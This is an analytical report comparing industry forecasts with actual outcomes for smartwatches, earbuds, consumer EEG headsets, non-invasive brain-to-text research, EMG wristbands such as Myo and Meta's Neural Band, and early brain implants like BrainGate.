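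Loup Ventures, an investment firm whose staff had used AirPods for a month, expected them to become a bigger product than the Watch. AirPods were slightly behind the Watch in 2017. MacRumors' *AirPods Shipments Expected to Double to 60 Million This Year* (2019), citing Bloomberg, put the number of pairs shipped in 2019 at about 60 million, while Apple shipped about 26 million watches.

In December 2018 Kuo forecast 50 to 55 million pairs of AirPods for 2019 and 100 to 110 million for 2021, according to Fortune (2018). The 2019 forecast was 8% to 17% too low, and the 2021 forecast was probably too high. Apple shipped about 16.5 million ear-worn devices, including its Beats brand, in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace it would ship well below 100 million a year, even with a strong holiday season.

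Analysts underestimated the wider market for ear-worn devices far more than they underestimated AirPods. In November 2018 Gartner forecast 46 million ear-worn devices for 2019 and 158 million for 2022. IDC counted 170.5 million in 2019, a forecast ratio of 0.27, so the market passed Gartner's 2022 figure three years early. Part of the gap may come from differing definitions, since IDC includes large over-ear headphones. Gartner's forecast for all other wearables was almost exactly right, so nearly all of its error was in ear-worn devices.

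### Why the wrist and the ear were easier

Smartwatches and earbuds are worn where many people already wore a watch or earphones. BI Intelligence cited surveys in which about 55% of people still wore a watch, and Apple had been including wired earphones with every iPhone. Many people, by contrast, do not need glasses. This cannot fully explain why smart glasses sold worse, because fitness bands also sold to people who had given up watches, and smart glasses sold poorly even to people who wore glasses every day.

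The devices were also useful on the first day, since a basic band counted steps and earbuds played music. Sales support this explanation quite well, because simple devices beat their forecasts while devices that depended on future apps fell short. IDC analyst Ramon Llamas said in 2014 that fitness trackers were easy to understand, while IDC thought the case for smartwatches was still unclear. As late as 2019, most wristbands shipped were simple step counters and heart-rate monitors. Glass, by contrast, depended on apps that developers never finished.

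Price is a weaker explanation. Xiaomi's band sold for about $15 in the United States, and AirPods sold for about a tenth of the price of Glass. But the analysts Elmer-DeWitt surveyed expected the Apple Watch to cost $416 on average, and Apple still sold more than 11 million in nine months. Headset sales have been lower in most years, although the Quest 2 cost less than the watch.

None of these devices points a camera at other people, so nobody had to ask wearers to take them off. But camera glasses have since sold in the millions, so the devices' usefulness probably mattered more than the lack of a camera. Reviewers ridiculed the looks of both AirPods and Glass at launch, but AirPods still sold well, so looks seem to matter less than reviewers supposed.

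Two other causes had little to do with the devices' merits. Phone makers removed the headphone jack, which IDC said was "practically driving users to purchase a hearable". Samsung and Huawei bundled wearables with new phones, so some shipments went to people who had not chosen them. Bundling had inflated the count of phone-based VR headsets too, but earbuds kept selling, which suggests people wanted them anyway.

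### Who still wears them

Many buyers stopped using their devices. Endeavour Partners, a consultancy, reported in 2014 that about a third of American owners of activity trackers had stopped using them within six months. In 2016 Gartner surveyed about 9,600 people in the United States, Britain and Australia and found that 29% of smartwatch owners and 30% of fitness-tracker owners had abandoned the device. The usual reasons were that the device was not useful, the owner got bored with it or it broke.

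At those rates, which sounded damning at the time, about 70% of owners were still wearing the device. The share still in use is similar for Apple's devices as a whole and far lower for VR headsets. The measures differ, though, and both wearables surveys were done when the market was young and few devices had had time to wear out. Surveys of enthusiasts are less informative. Wristly polled 1,300 Apple Watch owners and found that 61% felt fitter, but people who had stopped wearing the watch were unlikely to answer.

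In June 2019 a Pew Research Center survey found that 21% of American adults regularly wore a smartwatch or fitness tracker. That was about ten years after Fitbit's first tracker and six years after the Pebble smartwatch. In a 2022 national survey by the US National Cancer Institute, a little over a third of adults had used a wearable to track their health in the previous year. The two surveys used different questions, so the rise between them is only approximate.

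The share is much lower worldwide. IDC's forecast for 2026 implies shipments of about 200 million watches and bands. If each lasts three years and has one owner, about 600 million people wear one, or roughly one adult in ten. IDC expects smartwatch shipments to fall 3.7% in 2026 and wristband shipments 1.1%, partly because owners are keeping their watches for longer.

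## Consumer headsets that read the brain from outside

Watches and earbuds sold well partly because they did something simple from the first day. Headsets that record brain activity through the scalp have been sold to the public since 2009. Some makers promised that people could control computers by thought, which is much harder, but hardly anyone uses the headsets for that. The headsets that sold were toys, meditation and sleep aids, and cheap equipment for researchers.

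### What reaches the scalp

When many neurons near the surface of the brain are active together, they produce a weak electric field. EEG electrodes measure the resulting voltage differences between points on the scalp, usually 10 to 100 millionths of a volt. The skull conducts electricity poorly and spreads the field out, so each electrode picks up a blend of activity from a wide patch of brain. Jaw muscles, forehead muscles and moving eyes also produce voltages, which are often larger than the brain's.

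Laboratories take care to keep these other signals out. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Meta that works out what people are typing from their brain activity. The volunteers could not see their text. They looked at a small square that turned slightly with each keystroke, so that their eyes would not move along a line as they do in reading. The EEG cap had 61 electrodes, while the best-known consumer headsets have 14 or fewer and their users also move around.

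The researchers got little information from EEG. A simple classifier using EEG identified which hand a volunteer had used to press a key with 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It identified the key itself with 16% accuracy, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common character.

A standard formula turns accuracy of this kind into bits, the unit of information. If a user picks one of *N* options, the computer gets it right with probability *P*, and its errors fall evenly on the other options, then

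bits per choice = log₂*N* + *P* log₂*P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*) ÷ (*N* − 1)].

Lévy and colleagues cite a public EEG benchmark in which software identified which of four movements a person was imagining 43.3% of the time. With *N* = 4 and *P* = 0.433, the formula gives 2 − 0.52 − 1.36, or about 0.11 bits per choice, where a perfect interface would convey 2. At one choice every four seconds, that is less than 2 bits a minute. The volunteers in the Meta experiment typed 152 characters a minute. Ordinary text carries very roughly one bit per character, because so much of it is predictable, so they conveyed about 150 bits a minute.

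Some EEG interfaces are much faster than this benchmark. If every key on a screen flickers at its own rate, activity in part of the visual system follows the flicker of the key the user is looking at, and EEG detects this fairly easily. But the user has to stare at flashing keys, and an eye-tracking camera can get the same information without a headset.

### Toys, headbands and headphones

NeuroSky, a Californian company, made a chip that turned the signal from a single dry sensor on the forehead into a rating of the wearer's attention. Mattel used it in Mindflex, a 2009 toy in which a fan lifts a foam ball as the player's rating rises. Emotiv's EPOC headset went on sale around the end of that year for $299. It had 14 sensors, and Emotiv meant it to control games by recognising facial expressions, moods and a few mental commands the wearer had trained it to detect. It never became a common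 game controller, but it sold more steadily to researchers.

InteraXon launched its Muse headband in 2014 as a meditation aid, with sounds that change with the wearer's EEG, and later added sleep tracking. In 2024 the audio company Master & Dynamic released headphones that estimate how well the wearer is concentrating, using EEG sensors in the ear pads from the start-up Neurable. Several start-ups have put electrodes into earbuds, mainly to track sleep.

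NeuroSky, Emotiv and InteraXon are private companies and do not publish regular unit sales, so nobody can calculate a forecast ratio for the category. IDC's count of wearables gives a loose upper limit on sales. About two million of the devices shipped in the second quarter of 2026 were not watches, bands, earbuds or glasses. If IDC counts brain-sensing headbands, they are among those two million, along with smart rings and everything else.

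Consumer headsets tend to change purpose, as BrainCo's did. The company was founded in 2015, developed at Harvard and later expanded to China. It designed its first headband to measure attention and aimed to ship 600,000. Some Chinese schools tried the headband on pupils, but the trials stopped in 2019 after parents objected to the monitoring. By 2021 BrainCo was selling the headband as a relaxation aid. It added a sleep headband in 2022 and a meditation one in 2024.

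The technical reason for this drift seems to be that EEG detects sleep more easily than it detects a command to a computer. Sleep changes EEG in large, slow ways that sleep laboratories have relied on for decades, and a device can average the signal over minutes, whereas it has to recognize a command correctly within a second or two. Errors also matter less in a meditation score, because the wearer has no independent way of knowing how calm they were. Sales of meditation headbands therefore show that people will wear EEG sensors at home, but they are weak evidence that the headbands measure calm accurately.

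### IBM's prediction of mind reading

In December 2011 IBM published its yearly list of five technologies that it expected to change people's lives within five years. The text, reprinted in *IBM reveals five innovations that will change our lives* (2011), includes the heading "Mind reading is no longer science fiction". IBM imagined someone calling a friend or moving a cursor just by thinking about it. The press took this as the forecast, and SiliconANGLE titled its article *Mind-Reading Machines by 2016* (2011).

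IBM's dated prediction was much more modest. IBM said that "early applications of this technology" would begin to appear in gaming and entertainment within five years. By "this technology" it meant headsets that detect facial expressions, excitement, concentration and thoughts. The EPOC, which fits that description quite well, had already been on sale for two years, and Mindflex was already in toy shops. The prediction was correct, but it shouldn't count as a successful forecast because the event had already happened.

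People remembered the undated scenario around it, and ten years after 2016 no ordinary phone user places calls this way. IBM also wrote that doctors "could" use the technology to test brain patterns and "possibly" to help with recovery from strokes. Neither claim can be scored, because IBM did not commit to either outcome.

### Facebook's plan for silent typing

At Facebook's developer conference in April 2017, Regina Dugan, who ran the company's research unit Building 8, announced a system for typing 100 words a minute straight from the brain. IoT World Today's *Facebook Envisions Using Brain Waves to Type Words* (2017) reports that she expected it in "a few years' time" and said it would need no implant. According to Road to VR's *Facebook is Researching Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Facebook aimed it at everyone, not only at people with disabilities. It would reportedly be five times as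 fast as typing on a phone. Dugan said the system would decode only words a person had already decided to share and sent to the speech centre of the brain.

When the project launched, Scientific American's *Facebook Launches "Moon Shot" Effort to Decode Speech Direct from the Brain* noted that Facebook's target of 100 words a minute was about ten times faster than the best speech decoders of the time, and called reading the brain quickly with light "a tall order".

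Facebook's headset would shine near-infrared light into the head and detect changes in the brain's oxygen levels, according to UploadVR's *Facebook Cancels Head-Mounted BCI Research, Will Focus On Wrist*. But blood oxygen responds to neural activity over several seconds. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) also tracks blood oxygen, and *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* gives the slowness of that signal as the reason each image mixes together all the words in a window of several seconds. At 100 words a minute, a five-second window contains about eight words. Facebook would have had to separate those words or find a faster optical signal.

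Alongside the headset, Facebook paid for research at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), in which surgeons placed electrodes on the surface of the brain. Facebook wanted to learn whether 100 words a minute was possible and which brain signals it would take. When the first results came out in July 2019, Mark Chevillet, a research director at Facebook, told Fortune (2019) that they were a "proof of concept for us that silent speech is possible". But Facebook later acknowledged in *BCI milestone* (2021) that the people in those studies had been speaking aloud, so nobody yet knew whether the method would work for someone who only intended to speak.

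The UCSF team answered that question in 2021 with a man whom strokes had left almost completely paralysed and unable to speak for over 16 years. When he tried to say words, they appeared on a screen. Screen Rant reports that he worked with a list of 50 words at just over 15 words a minute. Facebook had promised more than six times that speed without surgery.

Facebook announced the end of its project on the same day as this result. By then it had built a wearable prototype that measured blood oxygenation with near-infrared light, and had tried new ways of sensing tissue movement from outside the head. It did not report that anyone had typed with the headset. It gave the prototypes to researchers, released its software, and turned to wristbands that read muscle signals, which it said had a "nearer-term path to market". Chevillet, who had left the project, told MIT Technology Review that an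 optical silent-speech headset for consumers was still a very long way off, according to Gizmodo Australia. Implants were not an alternative, because Facebook had no interest in selling them.

In its 2021 announcement, Facebook wrote that it had "always known" silent speech would be a long-term research endeavour, which is hard to reconcile with its 2017 forecast of "a few years' time". If "a few years" means three to five, the forecast was for 2020 to 2022.

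| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2011: early uses of brain-reading headsets in games | End of 2016 | On sale since 2009 | None; it had already happened |
| IBM, 2011, as the press read it: mind-reading machines | 2016 | No consumer product | At least 10 years |
| Facebook, 2017: typing at 100 words a minute without an implant | 2020–2022 | Project ended in 2021 | At least 4 years |
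| BrainCo: 600,000 attention headbands | Not stated | No published count | Cannot be scored |

### Reading typed sentences from outside the skull

Researchers have made progress since Facebook gave up, much of it at the same company. The strongest result without surgery is Brain2Qwerty, from Meta's AI laboratory. It relies mainly on magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. The skull distorts magnetic fields far less than electric ones, so MEG gives a cleaner signal than EEG.

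For the first version, Lévy and colleagues showed 35 healthy volunteers Spanish sentences one word at a time and had them type each sentence from memory while an MEG scanner or an EEG cap recorded their brain activity. One network predicted each letter from half a second of brain signal around the keystroke. A second network revised the predictions using the whole sentence, and a language model trained on the Spanish Wikipedia corrected the result. The researchers measured the character error rate, which is the number of letters to insert, delete or change to correct the output, divided by the length of the sentence. With MEG the rate was 32% on average and 19% for the best volunteer. With EEG it was 67% on average, and even the best output was rarely comprehensible. The version published in Nature Neuroscience improved these averages only slightly, to 29% and 65%.

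The system relied heavily on its language model. One volunteer trying to type "el beneficio supera los riesgos" (the benefit outweighs the risks) hit neighbouring keys and got nearly every word wrong, yet the system produced the sentence perfectly. The system's own mistakes also tended to be neighbouring keys. As the researchers concluded, it was mostly reading finger movements, not thoughts.

The second version appeared on 29 June 2026. Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each in an MEG scanner while they typed 22,000 sentences (*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*). The system got 39% of words wrong on average. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports 22% for the best volunteer. Unlike the first version, the system does not need to know when each key was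 pressed.

That last change makes the second version's score less likely to be inflated by timing cues. The first Brain2Qwerty received the time of every keystroke, so some of its accuracy may have come from typing rhythm. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) warns of a similar problem in studies of people listening to speech, where overlapping slices of recording reveal how long each word lasted. A decoder can exploit this without using brain activity.

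| Method | Task | Character error | Word error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, Brain2Qwerty v1 | Typing | 67% | Not given |
| MEG, Brain2Qwerty v1 | Typing | 32% | Not given |
| MEG, Brain2Qwerty v2 | Typing | 31% | 39% |
| MEG, best result for heard speech | Listening | Not given | 88% |
| Implanted electrodes | Typing | Not given | Under 2% |

The implant figure comes from The Decoder, and the one for heard speech from *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026), which attributes it to the weakness of the signal relative to noise. Character errors hardly fell between the two versions of Brain2Qwerty because the second uses a large language model to write fluent sentences even when the brain signal does not support them. For one volunteer, it turned "cars are not allowed on this road" into "had she not fallen down the stairs". Unlike a garbled word, a fluent false sentence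 does not show the reader that something went wrong, which would be a serious fault in a device that speaks for someone who cannot correct it.

Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports 61% word accuracy, compared with 8% for other non-invasive methods. If the 8% comes from the earlier fMRI study that The Decoder cites, which got 92% to 94% of words wrong, the comparison favors the new system, because the fMRI study had no finger movements to work from. Meta also says the system is capable of real-time decoding, but The Decoder reports that it has not yet reached real-time use.

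### Whether this brings a home device closer

For now, the result does little to make a home headset possible. The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) notes that the scanner fills a room and belongs in a hospital. The brain's magnetic field is hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's, so the scanner also needs shielding from its surroundings. Lévy and colleagues had to replace the springs in their keyboard with silver ones because ordinary metal disturbed the recording.

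Newer magnetic sensors work at room temperature and could fit into a helmet. The Decoder reports that half the sensors gave nearly the full accuracy, which suggests a smaller device is possible. Accuracy also kept improving with more data, but only logarithmically, so each equal gain needs at least double the recording time. After ten hours per person, the next such gain would take at least another ten. The system also learns from the user's typing, which a fully paralysed patient cannot produce, and people who can type do not need the scanner.

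EEG is the only one of these methods cheap enough for a consumer product, and the case for it rests on the idea that researchers have had too little data. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) attributes this view to the group that tried to match three-second clips of heard speech to brain recordings. *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (2026) reports that the right clip was among that group's top ten guesses up to 70.7% of the time with MEG but only 25.7% with EEG. More data might narrow the gap.

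The results for silent speech are worse. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* describes a 2025 experiment that recorded one person for an unusually long time with EEG, MEG and newer magnetic sensors, using only five words. When the person read a word silently, software identified it 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The useful signal came from the visual part of the brain about 150 milliseconds after the word appeared, so the software was probably responding to how the word looked. When the person imagined saying the words, the software did no better than chance with any of the sensors. One person is a small sample, but imagined speech is what Facebook wanted to decode, from an unlimited vocabulary, at nearly two words a second.

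Companies continue to promise that people will control machines with their brains. The start-up Cerebionics is building a portable interface for people whose hands, eyes and voice are busy, according to Tech.eu's *Cerebionics wants to turn human intent into commands for machines* (2026). BrainCo still favors scalp sensors over implants. Constantin (2026), in *China's BrainCo bets brain tech is a headband, not surgery*, considers the sensors easier to scale but much harder to regulate.

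Other companies have pursued Facebook's goal without reading brain signals. Tacit, a start-up founded in 2023, is taking reservations for headphones that let people talk to an AI assistant without making a sound. *Chasing silent speech* (Wilson, 2026), by one of Tacit's founders, describes four years of work on patches that read the muscles of the face, followed by a switch to radio sensing. The headphones detect movements of the mouth, according to TechSpot's *This startup is building headphones that allow you to talk to AI* (2026). Wilson had trained in a laboratory that specialised in brain implants, so he knew what brain signals offer, but he chose to build a consumer product on something easier to measure.

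## Wristbands that read muscle signals

In 2021, Facebook gave up on reading silent speech through the skull and shifted its focus to the wrist. An EMG wristband reads muscle signals, which lets the wearer click, scroll or write with small finger movements. Thalmic Labs, a Canadian start-up, released a forearm version called Myo in 2014, and Meta has sold a wristband with its display glasses since September 2025. Forecasts of when such a band would reach consumers were fairly accurate, but most came from people at the company that would launch it, who had some control over the date.

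### From a nerve cell to a command

A finger movement begins in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement. Neurons there signal motor neurons in the spinal cord, which signal the muscles. Each motor neuron connects to hundreds or thousands of muscle fibres, which all respond when it fires, so the muscle in effect amplifies the nerve signal. Thomas Reardon, chief executive of the start-up CTRL-labs, told VentureBeat (2019) that the neuron's own current is far too small to detect from outside, whereas the fibres produce "massive amounts of electrical activity".

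Electrodes on the skin record the combined activity of many motor neurons and several muscles. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes a research band with 48 metal pins, which give 16 channels of signal sampled 2,000 times a second. Pinching the index finger and swiping the thumb activate different muscles, so each gesture produces its own pattern across the channels. Researchers record these patterns while people make known gestures, then train a neural network to identify the gesture from the pattern. For handwriting, the network produces letters instead of gestures.

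Reading muscle signals at the wrist is easier than reading the brain from outside the head, because there is no skull in the way and the muscles lie close to the skin. Muscle signals are strong enough to interfere with EEG recordings. Each motor neuron in the spine also serves only to contract its muscle, while a scalp electrode picks up neurons that are doing many different things at once.

The band cannot read minds. Meta's *Human-Computer Input via a Wrist-Based sEMG Wearable* (2025) explains that the sensors detect only muscle activation, which happens after a person has decided to move. Facebook (2021) had compared acting on only some of one's thoughts to taking many photos and sharing a few.

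Some early publicity suggested that the CTRL-labs bracelet could detect a wearer's intention to move without any muscle activity (bit-tech, 2019). Reardon's demonstrations encouraged that idea. In one, a person pressed a button to make a cartoon dinosaur jump while the software gradually transferred control from the button to the muscle signal. The person made smaller and smaller movements until the dinosaur jumped even though the hand appeared still. But the band could only record a signal because a motor neuron was still firing and its muscle fibres were still responding.

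Reardon also said that the demonstration picked out a single neuron. The 2025 paper describes such signals only as "putative", and its gesture decoder does not depend on isolating them.

### Myo, the first attempt

Thalmic Labs took pre-orders for its Myo armband in 2013. The University of Waterloo's *New armband uses muscle power to control electronics remotely* reports that the founders sold 25,000 armbands within a year of building their prototype. They promised to change how people interact with technology, which is too vague to score.

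The armband had eight muscle sensors and sat on the widest part of the forearm. By the time it was on Amazon, it recognised five gestures, according to ITBusiness.ca, and Thalmic had shown it being used to fly drones and advance PowerPoint slides. The Next Web (2014) describes a promotional video in which a man stops a song by clenching his fist.

Thalmic missed its shipping dates. After one delay, it planned to send out the first consumer batch in the first part of 2014, and MobileSyrup noted that the extra time would help get applications ready. By June 2014 the company expected to ship developers' units in July and everyone else's in September. In January 2015, about a year after it had planned to send out the first consumer batch, it had shipped about half of its 50,000 pre-orders, according to Engadget's *Muscle-sensing Myo gesture armband will be on Amazon this quarter* (2015).

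Stephen Lake, the chief executive, announced the end of Myo in October 2018. By then the company had renamed itself North and was about to release smart glasses, according to business4you2me's *Wearable Myo ends production, soon to release smart glasses* (2018).

Myo probably failed partly because it mostly controlled things people could already control. The Next Web had warned that without widespread software support it would be "little more than a trinket on your desk", and a lack of software had also hurt Google Glass. The technology was also immature. Kaifosh and Reardon write that commercial EMG devices have been hard to control because the signal changes with posture, electrode position and from person to person. A11y Paradise's *Myo Armband* reports that Myo sampled each sensor 200 times a second, a tenth of the rate of Meta's research band. It isn't possible to tell from Myo's sales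 which problem mattered more.

Myo lasted longer as a laboratory tool. Researchers have used it to build public datasets with recordings from more than 600 people, and Kaifosh and Reardon describe research with Myo as the most direct predecessor of their own.

### CTRL-labs and its timelines

Reardon, who had created Microsoft's Internet Explorer, founded CTRL-labs in New York in 2015. The company had raised $39 million by the time it announced a developer kit for the first quarter of 2019, according to VentureBeat. On 23 September 2019, Facebook announced that it was buying the company to help develop augmented-reality glasses (Abril, 2019, *Facebook Is Buying CTRL-Labs, Neuron-Reading Startup to Help Control Its AR Glasses*). Bloomberg's unnamed sources put the price between $500 million and $1 billion. Andrew Bosworth, who ran Facebook's augmented- and virtual-reality work, said he hoped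 to build the technology "at scale" and get it into consumer products faster (MarTech, *Facebook looks to expand AR/VR technology with CTRL-labs acquisition*).

Two months later a VentureBeat reporter asked Reardon when people would be able to buy a neural interface. He said much sooner than ten years, then added, "I think it's sooner than five". He said it would be something people wear and might be part of another device. The five years ended in November 2024, and the Meta Neural Band went on sale ten months later as the controller for a pair of glasses. Reardon was slightly too optimistic about the date but right about the form.

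Bosworth was more cautious. In February 2020 he said high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces would "take generations" and would start with a single bit, according to Virtual Uncle. Later that year he said the wristband was "years away from hitting [consumers] in some form" and the full vision was closer to a decade away (UploadVR, *Facebook AR/VR VP*). In March 2021 Facebook wrote that its complete interface for augmented reality was "many years off", but that wrist input with limited AI might be possible much sooner. It expected simple clicks to come first and fast typing later.

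The most accurate forecast was an internal Meta plan. In February 2023 The Verge reported on a leaked presentation in which the company scheduled glasses with a small display and a "neural interface" band for 2025. 9to5Google's *Meta targeting 2025 for glasses with ‘viewfinder’ display and neural interface smartwatch* (2023) notes that Meta had earlier planned them for 2024. The glasses and band came out in September 2025, though the band was not a smartwatch.

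| Forecast | Due | What happened | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalmic: first consumer batch of Myo | Early 2014 | Consumer orders rescheduled for September 2014 | At least half a year |
| Reardon, November 2019: on sale in under five years | Before November 2024 | On sale September 2025 | At least 10 months |
| Bosworth, 2020: "years", not decades | No date | On sale about five years later | Cannot be scored |
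| Bosworth, 2020: full vision in about a decade | About 2030 | Not yet due | Open |
| Meta's earlier internal plan | 2024 | On sale September 2025 | About 1 year |
| Meta's internal plan, February 2023 | 2025 | On sale September 2025 | None |

These errors are small compared with those in most forecasts for glasses, headsets and brain-reading caps, partly because a launch is easier to predict than sales. Reardon and Bosworth were predicting a launch and gave no sales figures. CTRL-labs had a working prototype in 2018, and Facebook had the money to turn it into a product even if few people wanted one. Forecasts for Google Glass would also look only modestly wrong if analysts had predicted only when Google would start selling it.

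CTRL-labs' promises about speed were much further off. The company talked of typing 200 words a minute without a keyboard, according to Digital Trends. In 2019 Reardon said the aim was to match the fastest speech, about 250 words a minute, while the company's demonstration reached about 40. He gave no date for the higher speeds, so they can't be called late.

Reardon also said that he had "pretty much bet the company" on speech not becoming the main way to control machines, but nearly all AI glasses still ship without a display and rely heavily on voice. Few buyers have had the choice of a wristband, so this does not show that people prefer talking to their glasses.

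### A decoder that works on new people

Until recently, a muscle decoder usually had to be trained separately for each user. Kaifosh and Reardon trained individual models for 100 people, and for 98 of them, the model trained on their own data beat every model trained on someone else's. People's wrists differ, they make the same gesture differently, and the signal changes every time they put the band back on.

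The team's solution was to collect far more data. It recorded between 162 and 6,627 people, depending on the task, and trained one general model per task. The three tasks were moving a cursor by bending the wrist, making finger pinches and thumb swipes, and writing with an imaginary pen. In recordings from people the model had never seen, errors fell steadily as the number of people in the training set rose. For handwriting, the fitted curve is roughly

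character error rate (%) = 2.1 + 26.1 ÷ *N*^0.36,

where *N* is the number of people in hundreds. This leaves out a term for the size of the model, which is negligible for the largest one. With 25 people the formula gives an error rate of 45%, and with 6,527 it gives about 8%. Getting to 5% would take roughly 45,000 people, if the curve held that far.

The researchers then tested the models live on people with no meaningful experience of using such a decoder for the task.

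| Task | People tested | Median with the band | Median with another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor to targets | 17 | 0.66 targets a second | About 1.5 with a laptop trackpad |
| Pinches and swipes | 24 | 0.88 gestures a second | 1.45 with a game controller |
| Handwriting | 20 | 20.9 words a minute | 25.1 writing by hand without a pen or decoder |

Everyone completed every trial, which is a strong result for a device that needed no calibration. But the tests were short and supervised, and some people needed coaching on the gestures and the handwriting. The band was also slower than the ordinary alternative in every task. People type about 36 words a minute on a phone, so handwriting with the band is a little over half as fast. Kaifosh and Reardon argue that the slower speed may be acceptable when someone is walking around and has no free hand for a phone.

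The wristband's handwriting speed of 20.9 words a minute was reported as 528 bits a minute, compared with 100 to 300 for systems that spell out words from EEG. That conversion uses about five bits per character, which treats all characters as equally likely. Ordinary text carries roughly one bit per character, which would make the speed closer to 100 bits a minute. The comparison with EEG is fair if the EEG figures use the same convention, but 528 is not comparable with the 150 bits a minute of Meta's typing volunteers, which assumes the lower rate.

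Personal calibration improves accuracy, but the paper does not measure its effect on speed. The team tuned the handwriting model on 20 minutes of extra data from each of 40 new people. This cut the median error rate by 16% for a model trained on 6,400 people, and by about 8% for the largest and best model. By the formula above, doubling the number of people in the training set would also cut errors by about 16%, so 20 minutes of data from one user can reduce that user's errors as much as recordings from thousands of other people. The people who gained most were those for whom the general model worked badly. Tuning on one person's data usually made the model worse for others.

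Typing is harder to generalise to new users than handwriting. *SplashNet* (2025), a paper on typing with wrist EMG, cites a baseline system that got 51.8% of characters wrong for new users and about 7% wrong after tuning to each user. Facebook predicted in 2021 that people would "ultimately" type on a table or their lap, perhaps faster than on a keyboard. That is therefore still far from true for someone who has just bought a band.

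These results also qualify Meta's claim that wrist sensing is better for privacy than reading the brain. The claim is fair for unspoken thoughts, but if software can decode typing from the wrist, a band worn all day could in principle record what its wearer types on an ordinary keyboard, including passwords.

### Selling the band with the glasses

Meta markets the Neural Band as the way to navigate and select things on its Ray-Ban Display glasses. Handwriting came later, in an early-access programme that Ubergizmo's *Ray-Ban Display* (2026) reported in August 2026, about eleven months after the launch. In *Small gesture*, an Android Central columnist welcomed it as the feature they had been waiting for. Bosworth and Facebook had predicted this order, with a few simple commands first and richer input later.

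Each pair of Meta's display glasses comes with a band, so shipments of the glasses give a rough count of bands. Meta probably shipped 100,000 pairs or fewer in the first half of 2026. That is at most twice the number of pre-orders Thalmic had collected for its band by January 2015, though Meta has far more money and shops. Shipments depend on how many units Meta makes and where it sells them, so a low number could reflect limited supply as well as limited interest.

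The launch came less than a year later than forecast, but Meta has not come close to having a band that millions of people use.

Sales of bands bundled with smart glasses are weak evidence of demand for the bands themselves. Someone may buy the glasses for the display and get the band only because it is included, just as many people once got a phone-based VR headset with a new phone. Better evidence would be the share of owners who still wear the band after six months, or sales of a band on its own. Myo, the closest example of a band sold on its own, failed. But Myo's buyers could use a mouse or touchscreen instead, while people using a display inside their glasses have no good alternative. Demand for bands may therefore depend mostly on demand for displays.

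Researchers can now buy muscle-sensing bands from OyMotion, MindRove and SifiLabs, but many still use the discontinued Myo because it has an open software interface and large public datasets, according to A11y Paradise. A watch could give muscle sensing a much larger market, because people already buy watches for other reasons. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Meta Smartwatch Due September 23* (2026) predicted that Meta would unveil a watch with the Neural Band's sensing built in at its Connect conference on 23 September. Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) summarised the event as camera-free glasses, an AI device called the Muse Charm and thin VR glasses for the following spring. The headline products did not include a watch, so the forecast was probably wrong, at least about the date.

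### People who cannot move their hands

The band may matter more to people with paralysis, for whom a slow interface can still be the best one available. Many people with spinal cord injuries retain some connection to the forearm, but it is too weak to move the hand. Meta's paper on wrist EMG cites preliminary research with Carnegie Mellon University on people with paralysed hands. When they tried to move, they produced detectable signals at the wrist, and the software could identify the intended movement.

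People who lost the use of a hand long ago often struggle even to attempt a movement. *MyoGestic*, a study of a 32-channel EMG bracelet, describes a screen that shows them two hands. One demonstrates the movement, and the other shows what the software has decoded from their muscles, so they can adjust as they watch.

Kaifosh and Reardon trained their models on able-bodied people and do not know how well the models will work for patients, though they call the early results promising. Personal calibration would probably matter more for patients, since it helped most where the general model did worst. It cannot help someone whose forearm muscles receive no signal, because the wristband has nothing to record.

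## Brain implants

Even when no signal reaches someone's forearm muscles, the motor cortex usually still produces one, which an implanted BCI can record. A surgeon places electrodes in or on the brain, close enough to pick up the firing of single neurons or small groups. The person tries to move a hand, or imagines moving it, and software learns which firing patterns go with which movements and uses them to move a cursor. Most users have been trial volunteers who lost the use of their hands through a spinal cord injury or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The implant does not cure paralysis or restore natural speech, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Cochlear implants, which are far more common, work in the other direction and carry sound into the nervous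 system.

### Cyberkinetics and BrainGate

Philip Kennedy, a neurologist in Atlanta, began implanting electrodes in severely disabled people in 1996, and at least one of them learned to type three words a minute, according to *With Tiny Brain Implants, Just Thinking May Make It So* (Pollack, 2004). Pollack was writing about Cyberkinetics, which grew out of John Donoghue's laboratory at Brown University and wanted to sell a system called BrainGate. Wired's *Transforming Thoughts Into Deeds* (2004) reported in January that a product could be on the market by 2007 if the trials went well. In April the chief executive, Timothy Surgenor, told Pollack that it might be 2007 or 2008. The following March, MIT Technology Review's *Implanting Hope* (2005) reported that the company hoped to sell BrainGate within five years, a delay of two years or more.

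In June 2004 Matthew Nagle, a 25-year-old paralysed from the neck down by a stabbing, became the first person to receive the implant, a chip with 100 electrodes placed in his motor cortex. He moved a cursor within minutes of first trying, and later changed television channels, played Pong, and opened and closed a robotic hand. But the equipment was the size of a washing machine, it plugged into a socket on his head, and a technician had to recalibrate it for every session. Nagle said it was only marginally helpful to him.

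Other researchers disagreed about whether this justified brain surgery. Andrew Schwartz of the University of Pittsburgh doubted that email, games and television would improve the life of anyone who could still talk or blink, since computers controlled by voice or eye movement already made these available. Miguel Nicolelis of Duke University called the trial a "stunt". Its defenders replied that no animal study could have shown whether the motor neurons of someone paralysed for years still fire when that person imagines moving. The trial found that they do, and later implants for paralysed people depend on this.

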